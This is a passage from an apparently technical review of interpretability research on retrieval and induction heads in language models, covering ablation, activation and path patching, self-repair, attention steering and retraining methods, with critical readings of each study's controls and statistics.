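Switching off the LOCOS heads also lowered scores on ordinary needle tests in five of the six models, though more slowly than on NoLiMa, so these heads aren't specific to non-literal questions either.

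Two benchmarks, MuSiQue and BABILong, were used to test whether the heads matter for longer reasoning over documents. BABILong hides a simple story in a long text. The model has to work out, for example, where the football is after Daniel has picked it up, dropped it, picked it up again and gone to the kitchen. The story names many places, so copying a location isn't enough.

With the top 50 LOCOS heads switched off, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. Results for the other models were more mixed. Across 12 comparisons (six models on two benchmarks), switching off LOCOS heads caused the largest accuracy drop in six and a drop of at least 0.10 in eight. Switching off random heads changed accuracy by no more than 0.05 in 11 of the 12.

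On MuSiQue, switching off the literal-copy heads hurt performance more than switching off the LOCOS heads in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. Gema and colleagues think MuSiQue questions need both literal and non-literal retrieval. On BABILong, switching off the literal-copy heads slightly raised accuracy in three models, while switching off the LOCOS heads lowered it in all six. Neither list therefore includes all the heads a model needs to use a document.

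### Induction heads in few-shot tasks

Most studies that switch off induction heads test the model on few-shot prompts, in which it has to infer a rule from examples. Crosbie and Shutova switched off the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in two base models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They replaced each head's output with its average over ordinary English text. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

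In one task, the label "Foo" marks a sequence that repeats two letters, such as X H X H, and "Bar" marks a random one. The table shows accuracy after ten examples. Guessing would give 50%.

| Condition | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 3% of induction heads off | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Random 3% off, same layers | 79.7% | 84.1% |
| Top 3% kept, induction attention blocked | 58.7% | 61.2% |

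Removing the induction heads lowered Llama's score almost to chance, and removing only about ten of them, 1% of its heads, lowered it to 59.7%. But the random control also lowered Llama's score by 11.6 points, so part of the drop from removing 3% of heads comes from losing heads of any kind in those layers.

For the last row, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads running but stopped them from attending to the labels, colons and line breaks that had followed similar tokens earlier. In Llama this did somewhat less harm than removing the heads, but in InternLM2 it did more. As in Bayram's test on Qwen, a head with misdirected attention may do more harm than a missing one. The experiment shows that the heads need access to those tokens, though blocking the same tokens in random heads would have been a better control.

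Another task suggests that induction heads do more than repeat exact sequences. The model had to distinguish fruit-animal pairs from furniture-profession pairs. If the test pair was "mango shark", the examples never included "mango monkey". Switching off 3% of the induction heads lowered Llama's accuracy after ten examples from 99.4% to 69.4%, compared with 98.3% when random heads were switched off. A head that matched only identical tokens could find the earlier labels by attending to what follows each colon, but it couldn't identify the right label.

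The effects varied more on ordinary language tasks. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much a model gains from seeing ten examples instead of none. In Llama, removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores cut this gain by 63.8% on a task about subjective sentences, compared with 11.8% for removing random heads. On movie-review sentiment, the gain fell by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without. These percentages can mislead when the original gain is small, because a loss of a few points can exceed 100% of it. Hate-speech detection was an exception in Llama, since removing the induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

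### Repeating a list in order

Bajaj and colleagues ran knockouts on instruction-tuned models as well as base ones. They showed the models 500 random words followed by a repeat of one word from the middle, and measured the probability of the word that had followed it the first time. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, this probability was about 4.3% with one induction head switched off and 1.4% with 100 off. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was less than 0.1% from the start, below the 0.2% expected if the model spread its probability evenly over the list, so there was almost no copying for the knockouts to remove on this prompt.

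Removing 100 random heads as a control increased the probability of the next word in every model except base Gemma, to 6.9% in Mistral-7B-Instruct, so the control was not neutral. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some other heads normally compete with induction. They excluded the 300 heads with the highest induction scores from the controls, which makes the contrast with the high-scoring heads larger than it would be if they had drawn from all heads.

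The larger knockouts in this test also need checking. In three of the four base models, removing 150 random heads gave the same probability, to five decimal places, as removing 250, and removing 200 gave the same as removing 300. Removing another 100 heads should change the probability at least slightly, so the code may have removed fewer heads than the labels indicate.

A second test prompted the models more strongly to repeat text. The prompt contained lists of 14 letters, each list followed by a copy, and ended with a new list to repeat. The table shows how often the models followed a recalled letter with the correct next one.

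| Model | Heads off | Induction heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The two unmodified models scored 0.98 and 0.97. With 50 heads switched off, the gap between the induction knockout and the random control is large in both models, which is the best evidence here that instruction-tuned models depend on induction heads to repeat a list. With 100 heads switched off, the random control fails too, and in Qwen it scores lower than the induction knockout.

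Qwen's average score of 0.25 probably means very little. Bajaj and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.50, which is too large for 50 scores between 0 and 1 with that average. A standard deviation that large is possible only if the average covers at most four prompts, so the model probably gave no usable list on the rest. Anyone who reports such a measure should also report how many outputs it covers.

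### Heads that point, heads that write, and heads that do both

Park and colleagues directly compared attention with output in four vision-language models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Each model received several pictures and a question such as "Is there a bottle in the image that contains a sofa?" To answer, the model first has to find the picture with the sofa.

A *pointer* head gives the right picture more attention than any other picture. To find *writer* heads, the researchers trained a small retriever for each head and tested whether it could use only that head's output to pick the right picture out of 1,200. They took the top 100 heads on each measure. Only 35 to 47 heads were on both lists, though that is more than the roughly nine expected by chance.

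They then switched off five to 30 heads at a time from three groups: heads that both point and write, heads that only point, and heads that only write. Removing heads that do both lowered accuracy most consistently, especially with two to 20 pictures. Removing writer-only heads had about the same effect as removing random heads in all four models. Removing pointer-only heads had a modest effect on average, but the effect varied by model. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing them did little more damage than removing random heads. In InternVL3.5-8B, with at least five pictures and 25 heads off, it did at least as much damage as removing heads that do both.

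The writer-only result is a reason to be cautious about trained probes, because a head's output can contain information that the model doesn't use to answer. These heads do read the right picture, since removing its contribution from their outputs made the retriever much less accurate. Unlike the writer measure, LOCOS counts only what pushes directly towards the answer.

Heads on both lists may also have an advantage because they tend to rank higher on each list than heads on only one. Park and colleagues' result could then partly reflect stronger pointing, with writing adding little. Comparing heads that write with heads that don't, at equal pointer scores, would separate the two effects. The random controls were also not matched by layer, even though most of the top pointer heads are in layers 18 to 27 of 36.

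With ten pictures, the unmodified models answered only 66% to 68% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Yet one pointer head, the same in all four models, gave the most attention to the right picture in 79% to 84% of cases. Many of the errors must therefore arise after at least one head has attended most to the right picture.

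## Restoring and strengthening heads as a further test

Ablation can show that an answer depends on a head, but not what the head contributes. In the passphrase test, one head might carry the code itself while another only makes capital letters and digits more likely, and removing either could ruin the answer. Activation patching can distinguish them. The experimenter copies a head's output from one prompt into the model's run on a second prompt with a different code, then checks whether the answer changes to the first prompt's code.

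### Moving one head's output between two prompts

The two prompts should differ only in the needle's value. For example, the clean prompt could contain the code K7QX2 and the changed prompt M7QX2 in the same place. The two codes must split into the same number of tokens, or later positions won't line up. Both replies begin with "Answer:", so the model predicts "K" or "M" at the colon.

The experimenter runs the clean prompt and saves every head's output at the colon. The changed prompt then needs one run per head. In each run, the saved output replaces that head's own output at the colon, and the later layers respond as they normally would. If $D$ is the logit of "K" minus the logit of "M", the share recovered is

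$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{changed}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{changed}}}$$

A share of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a share of 1 means patching one head restored the whole clean result. In this invented example, $D$ is 6 on the clean prompt and −4 on the changed one, so full restoration means raising $D$ by 10 points.

| Head moved | $D$ after patching | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
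| A | −1 | 0.3 |
| B | −4 | 0 |
| C | −5 | −0.1 |

Head A carries information about which code the prompt contains. Head B could still be essential to the model, because a head that promotes all capital letters equally writes the same output on both prompts, so restoring it would change nothing. Head C behaves like a copy-suppression head, since its clean output works against "K". Restoring any one of the three doesn't change the answer, as "M" still leads in every row. Restoring several heads at once would show whether a group of them can change it.

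Like LOCOS, patching at the colon misses heads that do their work earlier in the prompt, unless the experimenter also patches the question's positions.

The experimenter can also do the reverse, copying head outputs from the changed run into the clean run and measuring the damage. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the changed prompt has ordinary text where the needle was. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, replacing one head's output in the clean run does no harm, while restoring one in the changed run brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, replacing one head's output in the clean run destroys the answer, and restoring only one in the changed run does not bring it back.

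### Following one route at a time

Activation patching measures the total effect of a head's output, including its effects on later heads. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in their study of GPT-2 small, limits the change to a chosen path through the model.

"Interpretability in the Wild" paired each sentence about Mary and John with a version that had three unrelated names. To find the heads that write directly to the output, it replaced one head's output at the last position with that head's output from the second version. The change could reach the logits through the residual stream and the feed-forward layers, but not through other heads. The paper then measured how far the logit for "Mary" exceeded the logit for "John", a lead that averages 3.56 in the intact model. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching the three name movers lowered the lead,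 and patching the two heads that suppress names raised it.

Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". They changed only what each earlier head contributed to the name movers' queries, and found that four heads in layers 7 and 8, which attend to the second "John", had an especially large effect. Patching all four shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John". The researchers then traced the values of those four heads back to two induction heads and two heads that attend to an earlier copy of the same name.

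In this task, the induction heads mainly pass on *where* the repeated name occurred rather than copying the name. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the last two groups with outputs from sentences that gave a false signal about the position of the first "John". This lowered the lead at least 88% as much as patching the four later heads did. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. Ablation would have shown only that the model needs the induction heads.

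The same approach could identify the earlier heads that direct a retrieval head to the needle. It takes many runs because each new target requires testing all the earlier heads again.

### When other components compensate

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads were now writing the name. They selected the eight with the largest direct effects as backup name movers. Before the knockout, four of these had already behaved much like name movers, while the others had behaved in various ways, such as copying both names equally.

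Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts.

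In one example, removing attention layer 18 made layer 20 raise the right answer's logit more. Later feed-forward layers, which often lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. That figure was measured on whole layers and on facts stored in the weights, so it isn't an estimate for a single retrieval head.

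Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary training text, in models including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-7B. They define self-repair as the gap between a head's direct contribution to the right token's logit and the drop in that logit when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. It was partial on average, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution, so that removing the head raised the logit.

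Some of this compensation doesn't involve any other component taking over. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor $S'$, which amplifies everything that remains. If $\ell$ is the original logit and $\Delta_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution, the logit changes by

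$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{head}}$$

With invented values of 15 for the logit, −0.5 for the head and 1.02 for the ratio, the result is 0.3 − 0.51, or −0.21, so a 2% rescaling hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers, though they treat the number as a rough guide. For one head in Pythia-160M, replacing its output with zeros shortened the stream on every token they examined, while replacing it with outputs from other text did so on 91% of tokens. They recommend either not using zeros or holding the normalisation factor fixed during the ablation.

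Apparent repair can also come from a later component that normally cancels part of what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this effect. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in its layer, offset at least 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of cases.

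### Reading a null result

A small drop after ablation can mean that the head does little or that the model compensates well. The head's direct logit contribution in the intact model helps distinguish the two. If the head adds 3 to the answer's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, compensation is the likely explanation, and measuring the other heads again after ablation will show which of them changed. If the head adds nothing and removing it changes nothing, that is stronger evidence that the head does little, although it could still act through later heads that other heads can replace.

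Rushing and Nanda think that searches for important heads mostly still work despite this problem, because partial compensation leaves a measurable drop. That is less reassuring for narrow tasks like the one about Mary and John, where the backup heads hid almost the whole effect. They also observe informally that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to be repaired. If that holds generally, a null result is more trustworthy for an induction head than for a name mover.

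A set of heads can also reproduce the model's performance without including its backup heads. Wang and colleagues' full circuit of 26 heads, run with every other head replaced by an average, came within 0.46 logits of the whole model's lead. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1. But when they knocked out the same heads in both the smaller circuit and the whole model, the whole model did much better because it still had its backup heads.

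### Checking LOCOS one head at a time

Gema and colleagues used activation patching to check their LOCOS ranking on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They removed or scrambled the needle in the prompt, restored one head at a time from the clean run, and measured how much the logit difference between the answer's first token and the highest-scoring alternative increased. They report this increase in logits rather than as a fraction of the difference lost when the prompt was changed, so the scores rank the heads but don't show how much of that loss each head recovers.

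Only two heads in Qwen and three in Gemma were in the top ten of both rankings, but both methods mostly selected heads in late layers. In Qwen, the patching heads were in layers 22 to 35 and the LOCOS heads in layers 29 to 34. In Gemma, LOCOS also selected several heads in layer 0, none of which ranked highly by patching.

Gema and colleagues offer two explanations for the layer-0 heads. Later layers may cancel what these heads write, which would mean LOCOS scores them too high. Alternatively, other heads may do the same job, so testing one head at a time would understate the layer-0 heads' importance. The first explanation seems more likely, because a layer-0 head computes its query from the current token alone and so can't use the question to find the needle.

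The knockouts support the LOCOS heads as a group, but patching doesn't support them individually. Some disagreement between the rankings is expected, because LOCOS averages over every answer step while the patching score uses only the first token. It would also be useful to patch the whole group at once. Restoring 50 heads together takes one run per prompt, compared with 1,152 runs to test every head in Qwen3-8B separately.

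### Using retrieval heads to steer attention

If a detector has found heads that locate the right text, a model should do better when it relies on them more. *DySCO* tests this during generation, without training. The idea for the method came from a task in which the model follows a path through a long list of links. As the list got longer, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. Its retrieval heads still ranked the right link among the top 5% at most steps, but they gave it less attention.

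Before each new token, DySCO runs the model up to its middle layers and averages the attention of the retrieval heads, which are QRHeads selected on Natural Questions. It blends this average with the one from the previous step, giving the older one a weight of 0.4. It then selects the smallest set of tokens that holds at least 95% or 97.5% of the averaged attention, up to 8,192 tokens. Finally, it runs the whole model with $\log\beta$ added to the selected tokens' attention scores in *every* head, which multiplies their weights by $\beta$ before the softmax rescales them. With $\beta = 3$, tokens that had 10% of a head's attention would get 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%.

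The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B gained 6.7 points on LongBench v2, which tests reasoning over long documents, and 3.5 points on a test of claims about whole books. It also gained 3.5 points on MRCR, where the model has to find one conversation among many similar ones, but the researchers had used MRCR to choose the method's settings. (The abstract gives relative gains of up to 25%, while the gains in the body are 22% on MRCR and 18% on LongBench v2.)

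A control with 16 random heads in place of the 16 retrieval heads shows how much the choice of heads matters in Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Normal generation | DySCO, random heads | DySCO, retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a path, 16,000 tokens | 19 | 20 | 33 |
| LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens | 43.4 | 47.0 | 51.2 |
| Multiple-choice questions, 128,000 tokens | 61 | 63 | 66 |

Nearly all of the gain on the path task depends on using retrieval heads, but random heads provide almost half of the gain on LongBench v2. The remaining 4.2 points on LongBench v2 amount to at most 11 questions, since the researchers used 264 questions from that benchmark across all lengths.

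These gains are good evidence that the heads attend to useful text. They are weak evidence that the model relies on the heads' output, because DySCO uses the heads only to locate text and then changes attention throughout the model. A separate search program that marked the same passages could produce the same benefit. A more direct test would be to raise attention in the retrieval heads alone and, for comparison, in an equal number of random heads.

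### Training against a model without its retrieval heads

Ma and Okazaki change the weights instead. Their method, RetMask, has a model answer a prompt normally and then again with its retrieval heads masked (set to zero). Preference training then makes the model favor the normal answer over the masked one more strongly than a frozen copy of the original model does. In one example, when asked to introduce a company called Chengdu Push Biotechnology, the masked model shortened the name to "Chengdu" and dropped part of the address.

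Nearly 300,000 prompts came from real conversations with chatbots and averaged only about 64 tokens. Ma and Okazaki then tested the trained models on HELMET, a benchmark of seven kinds of long-document task. As one control, they trained the same models against copies with an equal number of randomly chosen non-retrieval heads masked.

| Model and input length | Before training | Random non-retrieval heads masked | Retrieval heads masked |
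|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 128,000 tokens | 46.40 | 47.19 | 48.68 |
| Qwen3-8B, 128,000 tokens | 44.73 | 45.48 | 45.62 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, 64,000 tokens | 25.00 | 23.18 | 25.59 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, 64,000 tokens | 35.07 | 34.34 | 35.54 |

Llama's result is the most convincing. About a third of its 2.28-point gain also appeared with the control, but the rest appeared again when Ma and Okazaki repeated the experiment with prompts from another collection of chats. In relative terms, the largest improvements were in citing sources, from 3.09 to 5.25, and in ranking passages, from 13.73 to 18.16. Summarisation gained the most points, rising from 27.81 to 33.45, but the control scored higher, at 34.62. The control also scored slightly higher than RetMask on simple recall, the task closest to a needle test, though the untrained model already scored 95.

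Qwen's result is much weaker, with only 0.14 points between RetMask and the control. A second control, which masked heads drawn at random from the whole model, may have beaten RetMask's 45.62. Ma and Okazaki give this control's score as 45.86 in one table and 45.37 in another, and the seven task scores listed beside the second figure average 44.89. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small could easily be noise. Ma and Okazaki also chose the number of heads to mask partly by testing on HELMET, and choosing it this way slightly favours RetMask. They suggest that Qwen gained less because its retrieval ability is spread over more heads, and the unmasked ones compensate.

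The gains show that answers generated with retrieval heads masked can make better negative examples than answers generated with random heads masked. One possible reason is that the training strengthens retrieval. Another is that masking retrieval heads damages answers more overall, which would give the training a clearer contrast. In Llama, the retrieval scores of the masked heads rose by an average of 0.051 after training, compared with 0.001 for the other heads, which fits the first explanation. Scoring the control model's heads in the same way would show whether ordinary preference training also raises these scores. Ablating the strengthened heads in the trained model would test whether its advantage over the control depends on them.

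## How the head set changes with the task and the prompt

The retrieval heads a model uses depend on the task. Two question-answering tasks can rely on nearly the same heads, but two parts of a single task can share almost none. The heads that copy also change from token to token within one answer.

### From one token to the next

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* measured how the set of retrieval heads changes during an answer in five instruction-tuned models. The needle was "The magic word is" followed by a long random identifier. At each step of the answer, the researchers listed every head that would get credit under Wu and colleagues' score. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 13 heads qualified per step, and 238 of the model's 1,024 heads qualified at least once. The average Jaccard index between the heads at consecutive steps was 0.28, which for two lists of 13 heads means about six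 in common.

The researchers also compared the heads active at each step with a fixed list of the heads that score highest on average. The Jaccard index fell as they lengthened this list, and they conclude that the active heads don't simply come from a somewhat larger fixed pool. But the index has to fall as the list grows, even if the list contains every active head. With 13 active heads and a list of 100, it can't exceed 0.13.

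| Length of the fixed list | Jaccard index | Highest possible index | Active heads on the list (of 13), at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 7.0 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 12.4 |

The last column follows from the definition of the index. The active heads and a list of 100 together contain at least 100 different heads, so an index of 0.1236 means that they share at least 12.36 on average. The top 100 heads account for at least 95% of the copying that the score detects in this model, and for at least 89% in Qwen3-8B. The data support the opposite of the researchers' conclusion, because a fixed list misses very little once it is extended from 20 heads, where it misses a lot, to 100.

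For the knockout test, the researchers ran the model normally at each step, noted which heads were copying, then switched those heads off and generated the token again. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this ruined the answer at nearly every text length and needle position. Switching off the same average number of top heads from the fixed list did much less harm, as did switching off random heads. In a second test with 5,000-token prompts, accuracy fell from 100% to zero as they switched off more of the active heads, up to 20. Other heads started attending to the right token, including between 4.5 and 7 of the fixed top 20, but this didn't restore the correct answer. The researchers ran the same tests on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, and on questions that combine facts from several passages, and drew the same conclusion.

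The comparison favours the changing set because, by definition, it contains only heads that are copying at that moment, while the fixed list of 13 includes some that are not. The changing set also grows when more heads are active, so far more than 13 heads are removed at some steps. A fairer control would remove an equal number of heads at every step, chosen from those in the top 100 that are not copying then.

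A practical test found a smaller benefit from picking new heads as the relevant ones change. The test used five heads to select which parts of the context were available to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it answered questions. The F1 score was 0.559 when a trained predictor picked new heads each time, 0.510 with five fixed heads, and about 0.37 with random ones. With ten heads, the corresponding scores were 0.388, 0.377 and about 0.38, so the choice of heads hardly mattered. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed heads did better than those picked by the predictor.

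### Three tasks with long documents

Variation between tasks is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use heads detected on one task for another. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (Zhao, Yin and Durrett, 2025) compares three tasks in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, after extending both models from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of context by fine-tuning only the attention heads, separately for each task.

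In the first task, one paragraph among many contains the answer. In MuSiQue, the model has to chain three facts from different paragraphs. In the citation task, it reads ten documents and a statement, called an insight, and outputs the numbers of the two documents that support the statement. The researchers scored heads by how often they copied answer tokens. For the citation task, they also computed an insight score for heads that attend to the supporting text instead of the document number.

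To compare two tasks, they treated each task's head scores as a vector and took the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The similarity is 1 if the heads' scores have the same proportions on both tasks, and 0 if no head has a nonzero score on both.

| Scores compared | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Single-paragraph answers and MuSiQue | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Single-paragraph answers and document numbers | 0.44 | 0.74 |
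| MuSiQue and document numbers | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Single-paragraph answers and insights | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| MuSiQue and insights | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Document numbers and insights | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Questions that need one fact and questions that need three share most of their heads. The lowest similarity is between two scores from the *same* task. To cite a document, a model has to recognise the supporting passage and then write the document's number, and different heads seem to do each. The insight heads are mostly in the middle layers, which fits the earlier step of recognising the passage. A detector that only looks for copied answer tokens would miss them.

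This last comparison is also the best controlled, because both scores come from the same fine-tuned model. The comparisons between tasks use differently trained models, so training may explain part of the difference.

### The right heads are not enough

Zhao and colleagues also trained the models on synthetic versions of each task. Some versions replaced real names with four-character codes, some surrounded the facts with the same few repeated sentences, and the most artificial consisted only of lookups in lists of codes. The researchers then tested every model on the real task. The table shows Llama's results on MuSiQue. A head counts as scoring if it copied anything at all, so the numbers are much higher than with a cut-off of 0.1.

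| Training data | Scoring heads | Share also found with real data | F1 on real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 129 | – | 0.45 |
| Real names, repeated filler | 112 | 76% | 0.41 |
| Codes for names, repeated filler | 74 | 82% | 0.34 |
| Code lookups only | 100 | 87% | 0.32 |

(The paper's text gives the third F1 score as 0.33.) Most of the heads that score after training on synthetic data also score after training on real data. Training sets that produced more of these real-data heads tended to give better results on MuSiQue and the citation task, with rank correlations of 0.75 and 1.00 in Llama. The correlation was only 0.22 for single-paragraph answers, and each correlation is based on a handful of training sets.

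The number of scoring heads alone is a poor guide to performance. On the citation task, Mistral had 497 scoring heads and an F1 of 0.38 after training on one synthetic dataset, but 91 heads and an F1 of 0.40 after training on real data. The counts also mix the effect of training with the effect of the test prompts. Zhao and colleagues scored each synthetically trained model on its own kind of synthetic data, so a model could have fewer scoring heads because its test prompts were simpler.

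One experiment tested whether a weak model has the right heads but uses them badly. The researchers ran the same prompt through a model trained on real data and one trained on synthetic data. They copied the outputs of selected heads from the first model into the second at every position in the prompt, then let the second model answer without further changes.

The clearest case is the Llama model trained only on code lookups. Its F1 on single-paragraph questions was 0.48, against 0.82 for the model trained on real data. Replacing the outputs of 71 heads that scored in both models with the better model's outputs raised its F1 to 0.73. Replacing 71 random heads raised it only to 0.50, and replacing 71 heads that scored only in the better model lowered it to 0.43. So the weaker model already had heads in the right places, but their outputs were less useful. One possible explanation, suggested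 by Zhao and colleagues, is that earlier layers gave these heads worse input.

The result is less consistent than this case implies. Across 17 comparisons in Llama, patching the shared heads beat both alternatives in 11 and tied in one. One exception is the MuSiQue model with 74 scoring heads, where patching the shared heads left the score almost unchanged at 0.33, while patching heads it lacked raised the score to 0.41. In another case, patching random heads did best (0.70 against 0.51). Still, the successful patches show that two models can have largely the same retrieval heads and differ greatly in how well they retrieve.

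### Attending to every record or only the next one

The same model can also retrieve differently depending on whether it writes out its reasoning. In their counting task, Shan and colleagues distinguish broad retrieval, where a head attends to all the records at once, from targeted retrieval, where it attends only to the record the model will list next.

The broad score of a head is

$$B_h = M_h \cdot \frac{e^{H_h}}{N}$$

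where $M_h$ is its total attention on the $N$ records and $H_h$ is the entropy of how it divides that attention among them. The term $e^{H_h}$ is the effective number of records the head attends to. The targeted score is simply the attention on the next record. In an invented example with four records, one head gives each record 0.1 of its attention and another gives 0.4 to the next record and nothing to the others. Both spend 0.4 on records, but the first has a broad score of 0.4 and a targeted score of 0.1, and the second has the reverse.

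Shan and colleagues measured the broad score just before a model without reasoning writes its total, and the targeted score just before each new item in a reasoning trace. They then switched off the top-scoring heads on held-out prompts and, as a control, random heads from the same layers.

| Effect of switching heads off | Model and number of heads | Selected heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
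| Change in the count, without reasoning | Qwen3-8B, 32 | 54.5% | 4.0% |
| Change in the count, without reasoning | Gemma-4-E4B, 6 | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Rise in missed next records, with reasoning | Qwen3-8B, 128 | 60 points | 10 points |
| Rise in missed next records, with reasoning | Gemma-4-E4B, 6 | 80 points | 6.7 points |
| Rise in wrong totals, with reasoning | Qwen3-8B, 128 | 100 points | 36.7 points |
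| Rise in wrong totals, with reasoning | Gemma-4-E4B, 6 | 100 points | 56.7 points |

The tests with reasoning used only ten cases per model, but the differences in the number of missed records are large. The differences in the number of wrong totals are harder to interpret because the heads stayed off for the rest of the generation, so small errors could build up. With 64 heads off, Qwen still found the next record in at least nine of ten cases but got none of the ten totals right.

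The heads' effect seems to depend on whether the model is writing a list, not on whether it is in reasoning mode. When Shan and colleagues turned reasoning off and asked for a bulleted list of records, switching off the top targeted heads raised the rate at which the model missed the next record by 50 points in Qwen and 100 points in Gemma.

The sets of broad and targeted heads overlap. Head 30.5 of Gemma-4-E4B (counting from one) is among the top six for broad retrieval and ranks first for targeted retrieval. With only this head switched off, the reasoning model got one next record and one total correct out of ten. A head that attends to whatever matches its query could plausibly do both kinds of retrieval, since a request for a total matches every record and a half-written list matches only the next one.

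### Instructions and examples

Rewording a prompt without changing the task can change a model's accuracy by a factor of four. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model uses different heads for different wordings. It compares instructions such as "The capital city of Japan is" with lists of examples such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

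To find heads whose output describes the task, they multiplied each head's output by the unembedding matrix and checked whether any of the ten highest-scoring tokens was on a list of words for the task. A head qualified if this happened in at least 10% of a style's prompts. For example, head 16.25 promotes words like "cities" on both of the prompts above, and words like "companies" when the question is who makes a product.

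Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and examples. The heads also seem to serve the same function in both styles, since inserting their scaled-up average outputs from either style into the bare prompt "Japan:" raised accuracy by similar amounts. Prompts that failed tended to activate the same heads more weakly.

This is encouraging for anyone who detects heads with one style of prompt and studies another, but it isn't direct evidence about copying, because these heads carry information about the task rather than the answer. The paper uses "retrieval heads" to mean heads that recall facts such as "Tokyo" from the model's weights, so its results on those heads don't apply to heads that retrieve text from a document in the prompt. The researchers counted only prompts that the model answered correctly, which may make the two styles look more alike than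 they are in general use.

### Induction heads and the task in few-shot prompts

In few-shot prompts such as Crosbie and Shutova's fruit-and-animal task, an induction head can find the earlier labels by matching the colons before them, but the colons alone don't identify the correct label.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, score heads separately for task recognition, which is working out which labels are possible, and task learning, which is picking the right label for the new text. The recognition score is the length of the part of a head's output that lies in the space spanned by the labels' unembedding vectors. The learning score is the average amount by which the head favours the right label over the others, divided by the recognition score.

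Suppose a sentiment task has the labels "positive" and "negative". If their unembedding vectors are at right angles and have length one, a head that adds 3 to both logits has a recognition score of $\sqrt{18}$, or about 4.2, and a learning score of 0. A head that adds 2 to the correct label's logit and subtracts 1 from the other has a recognition score of about 2.2 and a learning score of about 1.3.

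In Llama-3-8B, induction heads overlapped far more with recognition heads than with learning heads. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked at about the top 20% for recognition but only at about the top 50% for learning, about the same as random heads. Induction heads therefore seem to help mainly by making the possible labels more likely as a group. However, the learning score divides by the size of the head's effect, so a head with almost no influence can get the highest possible score, 1.41, by adding 0.02 to the right label and subtracting 0.02 from the wrong one.

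Another line of work looks for function-vector heads, whose combined output can make a model perform a task on a prompt without examples. Yang, Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yin and Steinhardt as showing that these heads, not induction heads, are mainly responsible for few-shot performance. Yang, Cho and Inoue cite the same study as showing a strong overlap between the two kinds of head. Both findings can hold if heads in both groups account for much of the apparent importance of induction heads. Removing the top induction heads, as Crosbie and Shutova did, would then remove some function-vector heads too. Removing only the induction heads that are not function-vector heads would test whether induction heads matter apart from this overlap.

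In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the heads that describe the task in words are largely different from the top 20 function-vector heads, although both groups carry information about the task.

### Text in pictures

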